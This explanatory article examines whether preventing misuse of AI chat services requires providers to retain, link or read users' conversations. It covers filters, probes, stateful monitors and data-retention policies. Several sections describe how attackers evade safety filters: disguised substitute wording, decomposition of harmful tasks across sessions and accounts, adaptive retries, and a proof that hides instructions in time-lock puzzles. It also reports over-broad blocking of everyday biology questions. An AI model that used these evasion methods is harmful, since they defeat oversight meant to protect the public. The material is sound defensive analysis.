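# Privacy-preserving safety filters for AI chat services: does preventing misuse require monitoring what users write?

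## What it means to monitor an AI chat service

An AI chat service answers written requests with a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text. The company that runs the model, the provider, also looks for misuse by people who want help with cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Most providers automatically check conversations, store them for a time and let employees read some of them. Providers disagree about how much of this is needed to prevent misuse.

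The disagreement became public in 2026. On June 9 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began requiring 30 days' storage of everything business customers sent to its most capable models, including customers whose arrangements had previously ruled out storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only when software compares many requests. In August its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it could do without such storage. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing (PSP), which sends the company a narrow warning instead of the text. In September Anthropic dropped its requirement after businesses objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Its replacement,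 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), leaves the records with the customer.

Both companies accepted throughout that they had to look for misuse. They disputed who had to hold the text, for how long, and who might see it. The word "monitoring" is too broad to separate those questions.

### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks a chat service about a weakness in office software. The question is encrypted as it travels over the internet, but the provider's server decrypts it because the model generates its answer from the unencrypted text.

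In a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, such as Signal or WhatsApp, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company relays text it cannot decrypt. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) point out in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that a cloud model that received only the encrypted text could not produce a useful answer. Adding a scanner to a messaging app therefore gives software access to messages that only the sender and recipient could otherwise read. An ordinary AI chat service already processes every word to produce a reply, so a scanner there adds a second purpose for that processing.

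Serving that second purpose starts with a filter, an automated check that allows, blocks or flags a request. The filter is usually a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, runs classifiers on both the prompt and the response and assigns each detected harm a severity level. A second layer of software then measures how often harmful content appears across all of a customer's use and how severe it is, and checks for signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

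Meanwhile, the service keeps a log. For OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to its models, the log can contain the prompt, the response and the classifier's output, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. If the classifier flags an exchange, another AI model may check it, and sometimes an employee does. The provider may then warn the customer, close the account or, in a few cases, report it to the police or another outside body.

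### Five acts under one word

Privacy scholars have long divided the path that information takes into parts. Daniel Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* treats the collection, processing and dissemination of information as separate sources of harm. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from a chat to the police into conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. It relies on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Changing the recipient or the purpose creates a different flow, which needs its own justification.

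To determine what preventing misuse requires, it helps to distinguish five things a provider can do with users' requests: scan the text automatically, retain it (store it after answering), link requests to a person or an account, have an employee read them, and disclose them to someone outside. Existing services show that a provider can do each of these without doing the next.

Scanning without retention is common. When Microsoft has an AI model review flagged text, the abuse monitoring system does not store that text. Retention without linking also exists, though in a weaker form. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that, with the user's permission, the company keeps chats in a "de-identified format" for up to five years for training. But removing the account name from a chat does not remove what people write about themselves. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King,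 Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that contract workers reviewing chats for Meta routinely saw identifying details, and that reporters could name at least one person from the chats they were shown.

A provider can link a customer's requests without having staff read them. Microsoft lets approved customers with sensitive data opt out of human review. Its software still looks for patterns in their use and sends notices of suspected abuse, but no employee reads the prompts. Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate. Anthropic's 30-day rule had a similar default, since staff could open the stored text only through a controlled path that logged every access.

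Usually, a person reviews a chat and the company doesn't disclose it to anyone else. OpenAI writes in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user. The acts don't have to come in this order. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes reading without linking, in which reviewers at outside contractors read chats that Google has already disconnected from the user's account.

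Retention still stands out among the five, because stored text can later be used in ways nobody planned. For example, a court can order a provider to hand over chats only if the provider has kept them. During The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve records it would otherwise have erased, and VentureBeat reported that these included temporary chats and chats that users had deleted.

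The debate over whether scanning alone invades privacy predates AI chat. In a debate on government surveillance that Lawfare covered, one side argued that collection violates privacy even if only a machine reads the material, and compared it to an automated camera in a shower. Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill* adds that European data protection law does not distinguish between machine and human access. The argument applies only partly to AI chat, because someone who types a question into a chatbot has asked a machine to read it. The objection must therefore be to the machine also checking the question for misuse, and to what happens after a message is flagged.

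The claim that preventing misuse requires monitoring can therefore mean at least five things. The weakest version is that software has to examine requests, which is hard to deny for any safeguard that depends on a request's content. Stronger versions are that the provider has to keep the text, or that it has to know which requests come from the same source. The strongest are that an employee has to read conversations, or that outsiders have to be told about them. Evidence for one version is not evidence for the others. Anthropic justifies its 30-day rule by arguing that some attacks can only be detected across many requests. That argument supports keeping and linking requests, but it doesn't support having staff read ordinary conversations, and it leaves open whether the provider has to be the one holding the records.

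### Prevention, detection, investigation and punishment

"Misuse prevention" needs the same treatment, since people use it for jobs that call for quite different information.

Prevention in the narrow sense means that the harmful answer never reaches the user. For that, a filter needs the request, and perhaps the earlier turns of the conversation, only for a moment. It does not need to know who is asking. On ChatGPT, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans accounts only in very limited circumstances, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

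Detection means noticing misuse, including misuse that isn't apparent from any single request. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A person asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access and the security tools that can detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they suggest an attack. To detect this, software needs some memory of the first conversation and a way to link it to the second, for which a pseudonym is enough.

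Investigation means finding out what happened and how serious it was. OpenAI's investigations team starts from weak signals and uses classifiers and clustering, which groups similar items, to decide what a person should review. This work needs context and usually text, because a novelist and a poisoner can ask the same question. Punishment requires the most information. A provider can close an account without knowing whose it is, but a prosecutor needs a named person and a record that a court will accept. Cheon and colleagues argue that once a conversation enters criminal proceedings, its purpose has shifted from averting harm to punishing someone, and that a justified report to the police does not by itself justify that later use.

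Providers already make the first of these distinctions in their own plans. Anthropic's May 2025 report on the safeguards for its models lists real-time classifier guards and offline monitoring as separate measures. A provider that gave up offline monitoring would still block whatever its filter recognised, but it would lose most of its chance to find out what the filter had missed.

### What providers keep by default

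In late 2026 storage is the norm, and businesses have to apply for an exemption. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI judges it reasonably necessary to protect its services or others from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same 30-day period for the company's API. But if a classifier flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

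The main exemption is zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement for approved business customers under which the provider does not store prompts or responses after processing them. Filters still run, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing filters for such customers judge each interaction individually. ZDR also has exceptions. Whatever the customer's settings, OpenAI scans uploaded images for CSAM and keeps any that its classifier flags so that an employee can check them. Some API features, such as saved conversations, store data even for a customer with ZDR. OpenAI also reserves the right, on written notice, to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

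Consumers have no such option. ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, as The Next Web notes. What these users have is deletion, with a delay:

| Consumer service | Ordinary chats | Deleted or temporary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Deleted: gone within 30 days, with exceptions for security and law. Temporary: up to 30 days | May stay longer for security or legal reasons |
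| Claude | Until the user deletes them | Deleted: gone within 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
| Gemini | 18 months, adjustable | Temporary: 72 hours | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed them |

The ChatGPT retention periods come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and the others come from Anthropic's and Google's notices on their consumer products. King and colleagues read the policies of six American developers in 2025 and concluded that all six appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. However, their company-by-company comparison marks only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. In either case, providers routinely store the text of the users with the least power to negotiate.

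### Why most flags can be wrong

How much monitoring harms innocent users depends on how often filters err, which is hard to judge by intuition. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a filter wrongly flags, and precision is the share of flagged requests that really are misuse. A filter can have a very low false positive rate and still have very low precision.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of software that spots malicious computer commands, uses an example from the security researcher Stefan Axelsson. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it wrongly comes back positive for 1% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people tested, about 100 healthy people will test positive, along with the one who is ill, so a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease.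 People who overlook the disease's base rate, or how common it is, expect that chance to be nearer 99%. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

Suppose a chat service has 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are malicious, and the filter catches 95% of those. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | False positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
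| Malicious conversations flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | about 0.9% | about 49% |

In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Catching more misuse barely improves precision. A filter that caught all 1,000 cases would raise precision in the first column from 0.94% to 0.99%. Precision depends mainly on the size of *f* compared with *p*, and flags are right about half the time only when false alarms are about as rare as misuse.

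The result also depends on what the provider counts as misuse. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's harmful behaviour in advance, uses a base rate of 8%, an estimate of the share of malicious queries in real deployments. At that rate, the filter in the first column would have a precision of almost 99%. So a filter for everyday rule-breaking can be right nearly every time it flags something, but an equally accurate filter for people planning mass murder would raise almost only false alarms, because such people are so rare. Real monitors can also be much less accurate than this hypothetical filter. Even at a base rate of 8%, none of the models tested in *PreAct-Bench* combined a precision of 70% with a miss rate of 25% or less.

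The effect of a false flag on a user depends on which of the five acts follows it. If the filter only blocks, then in the first column one harmless conversation in a thousand is wrongly refused, and nobody reads anything. If every flag goes to an employee, staff read about 105 innocent conversations for each malicious one. The 2022 study of computer commands recommends accepting the extra false alarms and having analysts sift them, since a filter that raised fewer alarms would miss more attacks. That advice is sensible when analysts are reading a company's own command logs, but in a chat service they would intrude on users' privacy by reading their conversations.

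A second automated check can remove some of the false flags before any person reads a conversation. If it clears 99 of every 100 false flags and keeps all the true ones, the results change from those in the first column of the table to those in the second. About half of the conversations that reach an employee would still be innocent. The two models may well make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging the same crime novel, and the gain would then be smaller.

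## Filters that check each request and store nothing

A filter can run entirely while the model is answering, and the system can delete the text from memory when the exchange ends. This involves only one of the five acts, scanning, so a wrong flag denies the user an answer but does not expose what they wrote.

Providers build such filters in several ways, which differ in how much of the exchange the software sees and how much computing it needs.

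### Refusals and classifiers

The simplest safeguard is to train the model itself to decline harmful requests. The model already sees the whole conversation, so this adds almost no computation, and its only output is a refusal in ordinary words. This works well for plain requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports tests of Mythos 5 without any outside filter. It responded harmlessly to about 97% of harmful test requests and wrongly refused 0.03% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. When a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, the model declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already produced.

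Trained refusals add much less protection against jailbreaks than classifiers do. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested each layer of defence on a sample of attacks written by testers. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, and trained refusals lowered that only to 14%. Adding a classifier that checks the prompt cut it to 2%, and adding a second that checks the response cut it to 0.5%.

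The prompt classifier is a language model that the researchers retrained to score prompts. The service refuses a prompt if its score passes a threshold. A prompt doesn't always reveal what the answer will contain, so the response classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), this classifier estimates how likely the complete response is to be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high. Speed matters because the service cannot take back what the user has already seen. In one test, a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

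To test this approach, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. About 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, no one submitted a method that got all ten answered with at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give.

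However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. A later version, retrained to recognise chemical weapons requests, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but the evidence that people couldn't break the filter came from the prototype.

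### Reading both sides of the exchange

Testers later found two ways around this pair of classifiers. They could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text to get it past the prompt classifier, or have the model answer in substitute words that looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. To address this, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. It needed 50% more computing than the older pair, but testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt.

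Such disguises can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 32% under one attack of this kind and to 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore be using a much less competent model, although the gap between those two scores suggests that other disguises could weaken the model less.

The researchers then made the filter cheaper with a probe, a small formula that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. If *a* is the list of activations at one token, the probe calculates

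probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The main model has already computed *a*, so the probe adds almost nothing. For one open model of 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against some 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

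A single odd token can produce a high score by chance, so the system takes a running average of the scores before applying σ, which requires carrying only one number from each token to the next. The probe caught attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but it wrongly flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone.

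In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends doubtful ones to the separate classifier. The system then allows or refuses those exchanges based on a weighted average of the two scores. In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Software therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges the probe had flagged, with no person involved.

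OpenAI also uses two stages. Cunningham and colleagues say that OpenAI's first stage checks the topic of a request, such as whether it concerns biology, while theirs looks for signs of a jailbreak.

| System | Added computing (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
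| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in cost. The newest system adds around 1% to the cost of running the model, if the older pair still added about a quarter, so cost is no longer much of a reason to leave requests unfiltered. The gain in strength is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the last system and found one serious weakness. At the rate for the system above it in the table, they would have found about 1.7, so the lower number could be luck. They found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and much effort.

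A refusal rate of 0.05% still means 50,000 refusals in 100 million requests, most of them mistakes if serious misuse is rare.

### Rerouting to a weaker model

A provider can reduce the harm such mistakes do to users by answering flagged requests with a less capable model. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities to Claude Opus 4.8, which can't carry out the high-risk ones. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions and that the service told users when it did.

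The cybersecurity filter uses the same design as before, in which a probe checks all traffic and a separate classifier checks what the probe picks out. Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. A filter that stores nothing can therefore still respond to a pattern that builds up within a session, because the model needs the earlier turns to continue. The filter lacks this context for [misuse spread over separate conversations].

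In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts to break Opus 4.8 behind a filter similar to Fable 5's produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on single tasks, but the testers could not automate their attacks through the API. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's own filter. Within hours, its staff found a method that drew answers to single questions about cyberattacks. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not yet reliably extract complete long attacks.

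Rerouting also let Anthropic block many requests it knew were harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The classifier flags requests that are probably fine, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past it reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and at first blocked nearly all biology questions, including everyday ones about lab results and symptoms.

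Some users are therefore affected much more than the average of under 5% suggests. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers who could not fully evaluate the model because it refused or rerouted some of their prompts. It also shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. Forrester points out that customers depend on this control, but only Anthropic can set its scope and sensitivity.

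Telling users about a flag also has a drawback, because the message that informs a wrongly flagged user also shows attackers which attempts failed. Fable 5 launched with one hidden safeguard, meant to weaken its answers silently when people used it to develop competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Simon Willison, 2026). Within days the company apologised and switched to visible rerouting. It said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them strong would mean more false alarms (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

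### Improving a filter without users' logs

To improve a filter, developers need examples of misuse it should catch and harmless requests it should allow. Stored conversations are an obvious source of both. According to Forrester, Anthropic's stated reasons for its 30-day storage rule included finding new jailbreaks and reducing false alarms. If filters can't improve without stored conversations, a filter that stores nothing depends on conversations stored elsewhere.

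The 2025 classifiers show that developers can train a filter without using customers' conversations. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote prompts and answers for each category. Other software translated and paraphrased them or wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and another model invented new attacks. The researchers paid outside contractors for ordinary harmless text instead of taking it from customers' conversations. More training data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved the classifiers.

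The researchers tuned the threshold partly on WildChat, a published collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations, and measured false alarms on the 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. Using real conversations for this is hard to avoid, because researchers cannot use invented prompts to measure how often a filter will interrupt real users' conversations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic might also produce better classifiers.

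However, measuring false alarms doesn't necessarily require storage. In the December 2025 trial, software could count how many live requests the new filter would have refused and then discard the requests. But a count doesn't show which refusals were wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released that September, describes checking this by sampling cyber-related sessions from older models and having a language model judge which were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of the defensive sessions than Fable 5 had. Anthropic used sampled traffic, but a language model could in principle make the same judgement while a request is still in memory and report only the totals.

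Users can also report false alarms themselves. Anthropic asked them to do so through feedback buttons and an appeal form, which give the company the text of wrongly flagged requests with the user's knowledge. Expert advice helps as well. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. The company credits a rewritten constitution, new training data based on it, and comments from experts inside and outside the company. The paper doesn't mention customers' logs, but the 30-day rule was in force at the time, so logs may have played a part.

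Missed attacks are harder to discover than false alarms, because users have a reason to complain when a harmless question is blocked, but attackers who get through have every reason to keep quiet. A filter that stores nothing also leaves no record to search afterwards. Providers therefore rely on people who attack the filter and report what they find. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms in routine programming.

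Volunteers and paid testers are imperfect substitutes for criminals, however. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful testers mainly exploited the scoring rules, for example by prompting very long answers that happened to contain the expected terms. They also noted that testers were paid once an answer reached half the detail of an unfiltered one, and might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. Synthetic data and testers have been enough to build strong filters, but they can't be used to estimate how much real misuse gets past one.

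### What an outside filter cannot guarantee

Some limits on filters remain however good the training data is. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient prompt filter can work. Its main theorem covers filters that run much faster than the model and cannot see the model's internals when in use. The filters must also let ordinary prompts through, since otherwise a filter could be safe just by blocking everything.

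The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. The setter multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

the remainder when *r*, squared *t* times over, is divided by *n*. As far as anyone knows, a person without the primes has to do the *t* squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The setter, who knows the primes, can first reduce the exponent 2^*t* to its remainder modulo (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and then needs only a few steps.

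An attacker can use this to hide a harmful instruction:

1. The attacker sets a puzzle and encrypts the instruction with its solution. With some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted text look like random bits.
2. A simple text generator normally chooses each next word partly at random. The attacker feeds it these bits in place of the random choices, and it produces an ordinary-looking prompt.
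3. The model works backwards from the words to the bits, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it.

A filter without that much time cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. They also show that, under standard assumptions about encryption, even a filter with far more computing power than the model will fail if the attacker and the model share a secret key.

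The theorem shows that such models exist, and the one in the proof contains a procedure for decoding hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues accept that this is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real thefts, such as the 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain that took more than $60 million. They consider a model that its overseers do not trust. A company filtering its own model is in a better position, because it controls the training and has no reason to build in a decoder. The result does not show that the jailbreaks people use today are undetectable, or how often a practical filter will fail.

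It also doesn't rule out filters on the response. If the model decodes a hidden request and then writes out weapon instructions in plain language, a classifier can still recognise them. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, but it concerns cases where the harm is hard to recognise, and they note that output filtering is easy where harm is easy to judge. The main theorem doesn't cover probes, because they read the model's internals. It therefore gives no reason to think a probe couldn't catch a hidden instruction, though it doesn't prove that one would.

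The mathematical results also don't justify storing users' text in general. The attack in the main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle that a live filter has to skip, and storage would give a reviewer time to solve it. But storage wouldn't help against an attacker who shares a secret key with the model, because the reviewer still couldn't tell the stored prompt from a harmless one.

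## Misuse that shows only across many requests

The strongest argument for letting a provider remember what users send is that some misuse can't be detected from any single request. If an attacker asks only questions that many harmless people also ask, a filter that judges each request separately won't catch the misuse by becoming more accurate, because the evidence is in the attacker's other requests.

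### What a single request can hide

In a decomposition attack, an attacker splits a harmful task into parts that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the person who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. According to press reports, that person asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but didn't ask how to build a bomb.

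In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much splitting a harmful task into parts raises the success rate. They gave nine models two tasks, making a phishing kit and making an incendiary device, and counted a run as a success if it produced at least half of what the task required. On average, 18.7% of runs succeeded when one prompt contained the whole task, 26% when the parts followed one another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh conversation. For at least two of the models, splitting made no meaningful difference.

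Attackers can also spread the work over several accounts, so even a customer's full history shows only part of it. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2026, in which attackers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training a competing model.

When someone uses a customer's stolen credentials, every request may be ordinary, and the misuse is that the customer isn't the one sending them. A blog post on tianpan.co (2026) argues that this changes the pattern of use on the customer's account. For example, thieves who resell access generate text continuously, and others try one model after another to find out which ones the stolen key can access. The post gives reasoning but no test results.

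Finally, an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, can gradually go beyond what it is allowed to do through steps that each seem plausible. It may also follow a malicious instruction planted in an email or web page, an attack known as prompt injection.

Detecting these kinds of misuse requires very different amounts of memory. A filter that stores nothing can follow an agent's drift, because it happens within one session. Repeated attempts show up in a count of blocked requests, and stolen credentials show up in a record of when and how much the customer uses the service. Only detecting the split task seems to require the content of earlier conversations.

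### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of harmful attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it blocks all of *n* attempts is 0.999^*n*, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

A filter that blocks 99.9% of harmful requests will probably fail against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000.

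Real attempts are not independent, however. Suppose one attacker in ten has a method that works 1% of the time, and the other nine have nothing that works. The average miss rate is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts each, only about 10% of the attackers will have succeeded, instead of the 63% expected if attempts were independent. Correlated errors therefore protect the provider against most attackers, but an attacker who finds a weakness can use it again, and the average miss rate is then a poor guide to that person's chances.

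Attackers can also learn from being blocked. In simulations by Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, an attacker who stuck to one way of presenting requests succeeded 47.2% of the time. One who adjusted to each "allow" or "block" succeeded 99.4% of the time. The same researchers give a formula for tasks with several parts. If an attempt at part *i* passes with probability *rᵢ*, and the attacker can try each part *R* times, the chance of getting every part is the product, over all parts, of

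1 − (1 − *rᵢ*)^*R*.

If an attacker needs five parts and each one passes the filter half the time, the chance of getting all five is 3% with one try per part and 85% with five tries per part.

A rate limit slows the attacker down without changing these probabilities. At 100 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts take ten days, during which the provider may notice and retrain the filter. Banning accounts helps more. If the provider closes an account after ten blocked attempts, the attacker has about a 1% chance with each account and needs 100 accounts to get back to 63%. How well a ban works depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

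Both measures need only a counter for each account, but a lifetime total would be unfair to heavy users. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, a business that sends 20,000 of them can expect ten blocks. The provider would have to measure blocks as a share of requests, or count them within a limited period.

### Monitors that carry information forward

Researchers call a monitor stateful if it uses information from earlier requests to judge the current one. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how much the history of a single session helps. They built about 6,200 synthetic records of agents at work, some of which contained a harmful task split into three to thirteen requests. Language models acted as monitors, scoring how suspicious each record looked as it grew. When allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless records, a monitor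 that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the split tasks, while one that read the whole record so far caught 96%.

The flags were often badly timed. The monitor that read everything raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 17% of harmful records, and the best monitor did so in 50%. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Monitors also flagged many sessions in which the agent had refused, at rates of 28–48% for most of the models tested. A false positive rate of 10% is 200 times the 0.05% of live traffic that Anthropic's newest filter would have refused.

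For prompt injection, the monitor's instructions mattered more than its memory. Pramod and colleagues scored monitors by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor told to judge the conversation as a whole scored 0.52, while one that read the same history but was told to judge only the agent's actions scored 0.985.

None of this requires storage after the session ends, but detecting a task split over separate conversations does. The 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues covers that case, assuming that the provider can tell which conversations belong to the same user. Safety-trained models refuse its biology questions and weak models get them wrong. Only 50 of 4,800 candidate questions passed every test. When Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model, classified prompts one at a time, it scored an AUC of 0.71 at recognising parts of a split-up question. The researchers then gave it each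 user's 30 most suspicious prompts together, out of as many as 400, which raised the score to 0.86. A smaller classifier trained on such attacks improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

Keeping the most suspicious prompts in memory worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because an attacker can push recent prompts out with harmless filler. With enough filler, false alarms still rose considerably.

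Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, stores much less. Experts first list the components that each type of attack needs, such as a page that captures passwords. After every session, a language model reads the answers the user received and sets one bit for each component those answers supplied. Magnet combines the sessions with a logical OR, so a bit stays set once any session has set it. It flags the user when enough components of one attack are present. The researchers compared Magnet with two alternatives on 336 scenarios. Recall is the share of attacks a monitor catches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

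| What the monitor carries between sessions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| One bit per component | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

A short list of bits was therefore at least as useful as a selection of the user's messages. When an attacker flooded the monitors by repeating one session 25 times, recall also fell less for Magnet (from 73% to 66%) than for the monitor that kept messages (from 59% to 43%). But Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down. The test covered two types of attack by people who each used a single account, and precision would be much lower in live traffic, where attacks are rarer.

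To catch work spread over several accounts, a monitor has to compare users with each other. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one that works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor scores how suspicious a request looks.
2. Another model turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
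3. The system adds the request to the group of earlier requests whose embeddings are most similar, whichever accounts they came from.
4. If a group collects enough suspicious material, or the new request looks suspicious enough on its own, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to refuse the request.

The researchers hid cyberattacks in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81–87% of attacks and refused at least one request in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 66% and the monitor 55%, both with a false positive rate of 1.5%. Harmful conversations are probably much rarer than that in a real service, and the system's advantage shrank as they became rarer.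 The system added negligible delay to about 99% of requests, because its last step is rarely needed.

Six testers who could see how the system worked then attacked it for two months. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could split one attack across several groups, and the researchers adjusted the design in response. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop them try many variants of the same prompt, even when they switch accounts.

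### When accounts cannot be linked

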